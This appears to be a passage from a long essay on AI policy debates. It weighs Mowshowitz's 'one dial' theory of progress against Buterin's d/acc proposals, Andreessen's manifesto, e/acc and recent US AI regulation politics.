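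If enough people respond to what a bill contains, its sponsors have a reason to get the details right. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI bill by Wiener that would have made developers liable for some harms. Wiener later introduced SB 53, which concentrated on disclosure, and Anthropic endorsed it. At least one company and one governor responded to the bills' contents.

The single-dial effect may be stronger in some periods than in others. One newsletter reader noticed that opinions about Covid took time to settle into two camps, and that more nuance became possible once the threat felt less immediate, much as censorship eases after a war. Another blamed Twitter, suggesting that nuance does worse when everyone argues in the same place. Neither offered data. If they are right, AI debates will be crudest during an emergency, so it would be better to draft careful rules beforehand.

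### Buterin's attempt at several dials

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has tried to work out in detail which technologies to speed up. He began in November 2023 with *My techno-optimism*, a month after Andreessen published a broader defence of technology, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Buterin (2023) shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but argues that "not just magnitude but also direction matters". He says opponents of technology see safety behind them and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind and utopia ahead. He sees danger behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad, and doubts that the pursuit of profit will lead to the right one.

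He calls his approach "d/acc", a play on e/acc, the name of the effective accelerationist movement. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, and that don't require a central authority to hold more power. Examples include better indoor air, vaccines that any modern medical centre could make from open instructions, and more secure software.

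A campaign for air filters and secure software avoids much of the problem that the one-dial theory describes, because it asks people to build things. A listener who misses every detail still hears "Yay Progress". In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Buterin says developers may find this more appealing than being told to stop, because it gives them something to do. He had also seen people react badly to penalties. When he proposed letting donors to an Ethereum funding scheme pay to reduce a project's money as well as increase it, "lots of people hated it".

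Buterin (2025) writes in *d/acc* that the most compelling objection came from people worried about AI safety. They argued that developing defensive technology faster would be enough if the world had fifty years, but that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might arrive within six. In that case, they said, someone also has to slow the dangerous work. In response, Buterin asked which restrictions he would support if the risk were high and time were short.

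His first choice is legal liability for the damage that AI causes. He would put much of it on users, because they decide what the AI does, and some on the companies that develop or supply it. He also suggests holding owners liable if an AI hacks their equipment and causes a catastrophe. That would give hospitals and power companies a reason to improve their security, so a rule about AI would push other fields towards safer technology.

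If liability weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would authorise every device, so officials couldn't exempt a favoured army or company.

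Buterin tried to design this scheme so that it would not spread to other technology. It covers industrial hardware but not laptops, and he expects the nuisance of going online for a weekly signature to create strong pressure against extending it to consumers. He thinks it would do developers little harm until there was an emergency. It would still need agreement between rival governments, and he regards it as a stopgap because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what only a supercomputer can do today.

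He also admits that narrow rules go out of date quickly. He had rejected the charge that SB 1047 threatened open-source AI, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or $10 million to adapt. But the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a leading model for about $6 million. Regulators in that position must either let the rule become irrelevant or lower the threshold and apply it to more people. Lowering the threshold is also a kind of spillover, within AI, and it can happen even if everyone understood the original rule.

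By late 2026, Buterin was mainly concerned with who controls AI. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) opposes a plan he attributes to the blogger Scott Alexander, in which safety-minded companies race ahead, pause near superintelligence to make their AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this is in practice ordinary acceleration by people who trust themselves, though he claims only "medium confidence" in his views. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he now presents d/acc as a way to distribute defensive AI tools so that no organisation has a decisive advantage. He also suggests splitting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, between jurisdictions so that no organisation controls them all.

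Distributing AI tools widely is only defensive if they help defenders more than attackers, and Nielsen doubts that anyone can neatly sort technologies into offensive and defensive ones. Most can be used for both, and countries with nuclear weapons have often described them as defensive. A country could even kill people by withholding a vaccine, although a vaccine is not a weapon. Buterin accepts that the categories are imperfect. He has also argued that strong defence in one field can make up for weak defence in another, but a critic replied that good computer security does nothing to stop an engineered biological virus.

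Even where the sorting is clear, Nielsen asks who will pay for safety. It benefits everyone, including people who contribute nothing, so markets supply too little of it. He points out that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Buterin proposes new ways to fund such work, including a system in which human jurors compare pairs of projects and AI models extend their judgements to thousands more.

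Nielsen worries mainly about "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivial to make once someone knew how. Only ignorance protects us from them. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If some do, faster defence may not be enough, and people would have to avoid discovering them at all. That would require the kind of narrow exception that, according to the one-dial theory, people cannot get.

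## Whether the theory explains what accelerationists say

People can act on the one-dial theory even if it is false, so housing laws and polls can't show whether Mowshowitz is right about Cowen's and Andreessen's motives. The statements and actions of these men and other accelerationists may provide a little evidence, as long as the rival explanations predict different statements or actions.

### The rival explanations

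Readers soon offered several explanations. One commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thought that Cowen, and especially Andreessen, were doing "normal motivated reasoning", which means settling on a conclusion long before looking at the arguments in detail. Another reader suggested that Andreessen presents himself as a thought leader because it brings start-ups and investors' money to his firm. By the time Mowshowitz spoke to Russ Roberts on EconTalk that August, he had come to prefer a plainer explanation, that people who oppose regulation in other fields, where he thinks they are usually right, oppose it in AI out of habit. Cowen and Andreessen may also simply think the risk from AI is small.

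| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Deliberate messaging, as in the essay | The speaker concedes more in private than in public, shrugs off refutations and cheers for progress in every field |
| Habit of opposing regulation | Stock arguments from other fields turn up in AI, and the speaker may give way if someone shows why AI is different |
| Motivated reasoning | The speaker believes his arguments, even in private, and demands far more proof from opponents than from allies |
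| Investments | The speaker fights hardest for the technologies he has money in and tolerates rules that cost him nothing |
| Sincere belief that the risk is small | The speaker gives the same reasons for years, to any audience, and spends little effort on the details of the danger |

Only deliberate messaging requires the speaker to know that his arguments are weak, so the best test of it would be what he says in private. The other explanations could all be true of one person, such as an investor who talks himself into a view, holds it sincerely and repeats it out of habit.

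### Cowen and Andreessen respond

Mowshowitz reports that Cowen denies arguing this way. His denial isn't conclusive, because someone arguing this way deliberately would also have reason to deny it. Mowshowitz also appears to have written, in a newsletter comment, that Cowen makes some of his points more directly in person, and that this is "far more helpful". That is some evidence of the gap between public and private speech that the theory predicts. But most people are blunter in conversation than in a newspaper column, and the comment includes no claim that Cowen privately concedes the danger.

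In March 2023, before the statement on extinction was published, Cowen also gave a reason for not arguing point by point. He wrote on Marginal Revolution that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a technology as important as AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", treating every specific scenario as unlikely, and thought it was a mistake to argue with worried people on their own terms. Someone who believes this might well respond to an extinction warning by discussing how Congress will receive it. Mowshowitz thinks Cowen is wrong, but Cowen can hold this view about AI's effects without believing that technology has a single dial.

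Cowen's later forecasts also don't sound like cheerleading. In January 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI might raise annual economic growth by about half a percentage point, because people and institutions would slow its spread. A modest forecast may calm people who fear AI, but it is an odd choice for a writer trying to shout "Yay Progress" as effectively as possible.

There is less evidence about Andreessen. According to Mowshowitz, Andreessen blocked Patel on Twitter after Patel published a point-by-point reply to Andreessen's June essay. This fits the theory, because someone who uses arguments as soldiers gains nothing from debating whether those arguments are sound. But irritation would explain it just as well, and Andreessen already had a reputation for blocking people freely.

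One critic thought Andreessen's arguments needed no special explanation, because in the critic's view he reasons badly about other things too. The critic's example was Web3, a plan to rebuild the internet around cryptocurrency, and the critic said Andreessen couldn't coherently explain any use for it, although his firm had invested $7.6 billion in the area. If so, only Cowen's arguments would still need explaining. But Web3 is a technology and Andreessen had money in it, so we would expect him to defend it whether he was thinking in terms of the dial or protecting his investments.

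Mowshowitz returned to the loss of nuance in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had spent roughly the first 80% of an interview on existential risk. He then said it was possible, though unlikely, that people would become so worried about AI that they never built AGI, which he would consider a tragedy. Marginal Revolution linked to a long tweet about the interview, and Mowshowitz asked, "What exactly changed?" People had heard a careful two-part view as news that Bostrom had changed his mind. This supports the theory's claim about audiences, but the theory assumes that Cowen can follow such a view himself and doubts only that the public can.

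### Hanson's case

Hanson kept objecting to the word "extinction" after Mowshowitz apologized. In the new wording, the machines that replace us "mostly" did not share our values. Hanson called that too strong, since he expects some differences but not mostly different values. He agreed that change will probably be faster in future but couldn't see what speed had to do with extinction. In one version of the essay, the machines now "mostly do not share many of our values". Another reader pointed out that our ancestor of a million years ago was *Homo erectus*, which most people do call extinct.

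Hanson supports the maximal Yay Progress position on its merits. He regards the machines as our descendants and prefers that future to the alternative. His position doesn't require him to think the public is incapable of nuance, and in the 2020 argument about variolation he insisted on a distinction that Cowen thought would get lost. So a person can want the dial at its highest setting without believing that there is only one dial. Mowshowitz also had trouble describing Hanson's view, even though Hanson explains it openly. That is a reason for caution about the motives the theory attributes to Cowen and Andreessen, which they have never confirmed.

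### Andreessen's neighbourhood

If Andreessen wanted to push progress up wherever he could, housing would be an obvious place to start. In his 2020 essay "It's Time to Build", he complained that American cities with growing economies could not build nearly enough housing. One reader asked Mowshowitz how to reconcile this with Andreessen's opposition to new housing near his own home.

Andreessen lives in Atherton, California, which was the most expensive zip code in the United States in 2022. The state required the town to plan for 348 new homes over eight years. Bloomberg Opinion's *Marc Andreessen's Housing NIMBYism Is Losing Ground* (2022) describes a proposal to rezone nine lots for 137 homes in multi-family buildings. On 25 June 2022, Andreessen and his wife, Laura Arrillaga-Andreessen, emailed their objections to the mayor and council. The Real Deal's *Marc Andreessen opposes apartments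 in America's richest town* (2022) cites The Atlantic's report that the town's planning office confirmed the email was authentic.

Lodewick (2022), in *The Silicon Valley royalty that populates America’s richest town*, quotes the email's demand that the town "IMMEDIATELY REMOVE" the projects and its prediction that they would "MASSIVELY decrease our home values". The town removed the projects from its plan in July. Andreessen did not respond to reporters' requests for comment. The Bloomberg Opinion columnist suspects that his wife wrote the email, because it uses "I" and doesn't sound like him, but he signed it.

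The episode fits self-interest better than a general wish to see things built. It is weaker evidence against the one-dial theory, which is about what people say to move public opinion. People don't write to a town council about noise and traffic to change the national mood, and many who support more housing in general oppose it near their own homes. Still, the couple were seeking a narrow exception through politics, and they seem to have expected to get one.

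### The manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023, four months after Mowshowitz's essay, Andreessen (2023) came close to describing a single dial. He wrote that society had endured six decades of a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life, and listed its names, starting with "existential risk" and continuing with "sustainability", "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "risk management", "de-growth" and others. His list puts a researcher worried about extinction from AI in the same campaign as a company's sustainability officer.

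Andreessen also believes in something like spillover, in which people use an idea they accepted about one technology against the next. He writes that the "same bad ideas" that effectively outlawed nuclear fission will be used to try to outlaw fusion. He blames the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should be held back until there is evidence that it is safe. He says its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power, though historians more often trace it to West German environmental law in the 1970s.

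So far, this seems to support Mowshowitz's theory. But the theory also says that believers in the dial would like a narrow exception for extinction, and give it up only because politics can't deliver one. Andreessen's manifesto gives no sign that he wants such an exception. He writes that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology created, and that all the machines work for us.

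The journalist Matt Yglesias calls this the "Techno-Optimist's Fallacy". His definition, quoted in New Savanna's *Tech Utopians and AI Doomers are two sides of the same coin* (2023), starts from the true observation that technological progress has been enormously good on net and infers that every instance of it is good. In Slow Boring's *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy*, Yglesias says he kept abandoning drafts of the article because he couldn't quite believe that anyone thought this, until Andreessen published the manifesto.

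A reader of Slow Boring connected the two ideas and credited Mowshowitz with "the dial of progress fallacy", but Mowshowitz doesn't call the dial a fallacy. The ideas also differ in subject, since Yglesias describes a mistake about technology and the one-dial theory is about politics. Someone could accept the theory while knowing that some inventions are terrible.

Yglesias also thinks some people are so annoyed by Luddites, socialists and advocates of de-growth that they have come to believe it is never right to worry about a new technology. This explains why the manifesto devotes so much space to enemies. Cowen uses the term "mood affiliation" for a closely related error, in which people choose an attitude first and then adopt opinions that match it. If that is what happened to Andreessen, he does think of technology as having a single dial, but he didn't adopt that view as a strategy.

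The manifesto's most extreme claim is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". Andreessen gives car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire as examples of deaths that AI could prevent. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end. It conceded that some critics match Andreessen's description. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, saw no positive use for generative AI.

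A rough calculation shows that the murder claim depends on how much a safety rule lowers the chance of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, a rule that delayed it by a year would result in 60 million deaths. But about eight billion people are alive, so the rule would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI could prevent one million deaths a year, the threshold would be about 0.0125 points.

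Andreessen's claim therefore makes sense if he thinks the risk is close to zero, or that no rule could reduce it. He had already argued in June that the idea of such a risk was a category error. The manifesto fits sincere belief, strengthened by dislike of the other side, at least as well as it fits deliberate messaging.

### "Decels"

The first two names on the manifesto's list of "patron saints" are @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism. Beff Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as Guillaume Verdon, announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. He has admitted the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*.

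Members of the movement call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. The word covers anyone passive or overly cautious about the future, from AI safety researchers to employees settled in comfortable jobs at big technology companies. This usage fits the one-dial theory, because someone who wants to slow one technology gets the same label as someone who wants to slow them all. Jezos has said that acceleration is the only option and that "degrowth is death".

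The founders make finer distinctions when they are serious. Bayeslord complained about people who claimed that e/acc opposed alignment work, which tries to make AI do what people want. He called "reliability engineering" valuable, but added that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". Someone who believes in the dial could say this too, because technical safety work doesn't require anyone to ask permission. But it shows that even a movement built on slogans can publicly separate safety research from regulation.

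E/acc had obvious problems as deliberate messaging. The musician Grimes warned its founders that they were "freaking people out" and pushing them to demand government regulation. If she was right, the "Yay Progress" message was moving the dial toward less progress.

*Tech Strikes Back* instead explains the movement through the industry's recent history. Outsiders admired technology companies until the mid-2010s, then began blaming them for loneliness, high rents and Donald Trump's election in 2016. Venture capital funding collapsed after its 2022 peak, and AI became the industry's main source of optimism. Then prominent AI builders began warning that their own product was dangerous. Some technologists saw this as one more surrender, which would explain their anger without any theory about what the public can understand. It would also explain why they defended AI in particular so fiercely.

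### Officials and political money

In 2025, people with accelerationist views gained power. Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that February that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building. According to Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?*, Washington's AI policy was controlled by accelerationists, who think faster technological progress is almost always better and regulation almost always bad. President Trump had ended the minimal federal AI regulation he inherited and was considering an order to punish states that passed their own. He signed an order against state AI laws that December.

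By that definition, the same officials should have been speeding up everything else, but they weren't. On his first day back in office, Trump suspended new leasing for offshore wind farms. In May 2025, he restricted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which Mowshowitz gives as an example of something to hold back. The administration was promoting AI and nuclear power at the time, so it was setting policy separately for different technologies.

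Even on AI, the officials made exceptions. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 condemned "onerous" regulation but also called for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and for testing the most advanced models for national security risks. It also called for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers, to prevent anyone from using AI to help build a pathogen. Trump's December order asked for a federal law to override state AI rules but left room for state laws protecting children. These documents contained the sort of detail that general slogans about speed are supposed to crowd out.

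In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would favour it over its competitors. He repeated Andreessen's Bootlegger argument but aimed it at a single company. The habit explanation predicts such repetition, although someone choosing their message deliberately would also reuse a line that works.

Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a group of political committees that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The group argued that differing state laws would slow American companies and help China, and it asked for a single set of national rules. It did not campaign for apartments or power lines. This fits the investment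 explanation, though political committees usually specialise.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards. Anthropic builds advanced AI as fast as almost any company, so this contest is hard to describe as one between friends and enemies of progress. Companies on both sides want the technology but disagree about the rules for it.

### The same dial, turned both ways

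*Why the Progress Debate Goes Nowhere*, published in The New Atlantis in autumn 2024, uses the same image without mentioning Mowshowitz. It places the dial "somewhere in Marc Andreessen's brain", where he has turned it to the maximum. Mowshowitz puts the dial in society and treats Andreessen as responding to it, whereas in the later essay Andreessen himself has confused many different things with one another.

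The essay pairs Andreessen with Paul Kingsnorth, a British writer who opposes industrial civilisation. In 2009, Kingsnorth and Dougald Hine published the "Dark Mountain Manifesto", which calls progress a myth that has led the planet into "ecocide" and urges writers and artists to begin the work of "uncivilisation". Kingsnorth has since said he opposes progress and favours a pre-industrial life on a human scale. Unlike Andreessen, he wants to turn the dial down, but both men treat progress as another name for modern civilisation, to be accepted or rejected as a whole.

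The essay borrows a distinction from the German philosopher Robert Spaemann. Builders make progress on a house because each step brings it closer to completion, and if the roofers never come, the finished walls were not progress after all. A pianist who practises a Beethoven sonata makes progress even if she never masters it, because she is getting better at something worthwhile in itself. You can check whether a step helped complete the house, but you have to judge whether playing the piano is good.

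Andreessen talks about technology as a house builder might, as a means to an end. He names a problem, such as hunger or darkness, and then the technology that solved it. But according to the essay, he values building for its own sake, as the pianist values playing, and never says why building deserves that status. Kingsnorth has a clearer idea of the life he wants, with close communities and meaningful work, but he won't build the things that might make it possible for other people.

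This is a little unfair to Andreessen, whose manifesto does name goals, including cheap energy, goods that cost almost nothing and a population of 50 billion. He also says abundance gives people room to choose their own religion, politics and way of living. The essay treats this as an absence of content, but a liberal would call it a reason to want abundance, because people disagree about the good life and wealth lets more of them pursue their own version.

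The criticism is stronger when applied to a particular technology. If the purpose of AI is to cure diseases, we can ask which systems help and whether a given rule would hinder them. Those questions don't arise if the purpose is simply to keep moving, so every rule looks like an obstacle. The essay recommends that both camps stop arguing about progress in general and say what they want for a particular place. They might want a bridge that brings in business or a street with a library and room for children to play, and a town could reasonably want both.
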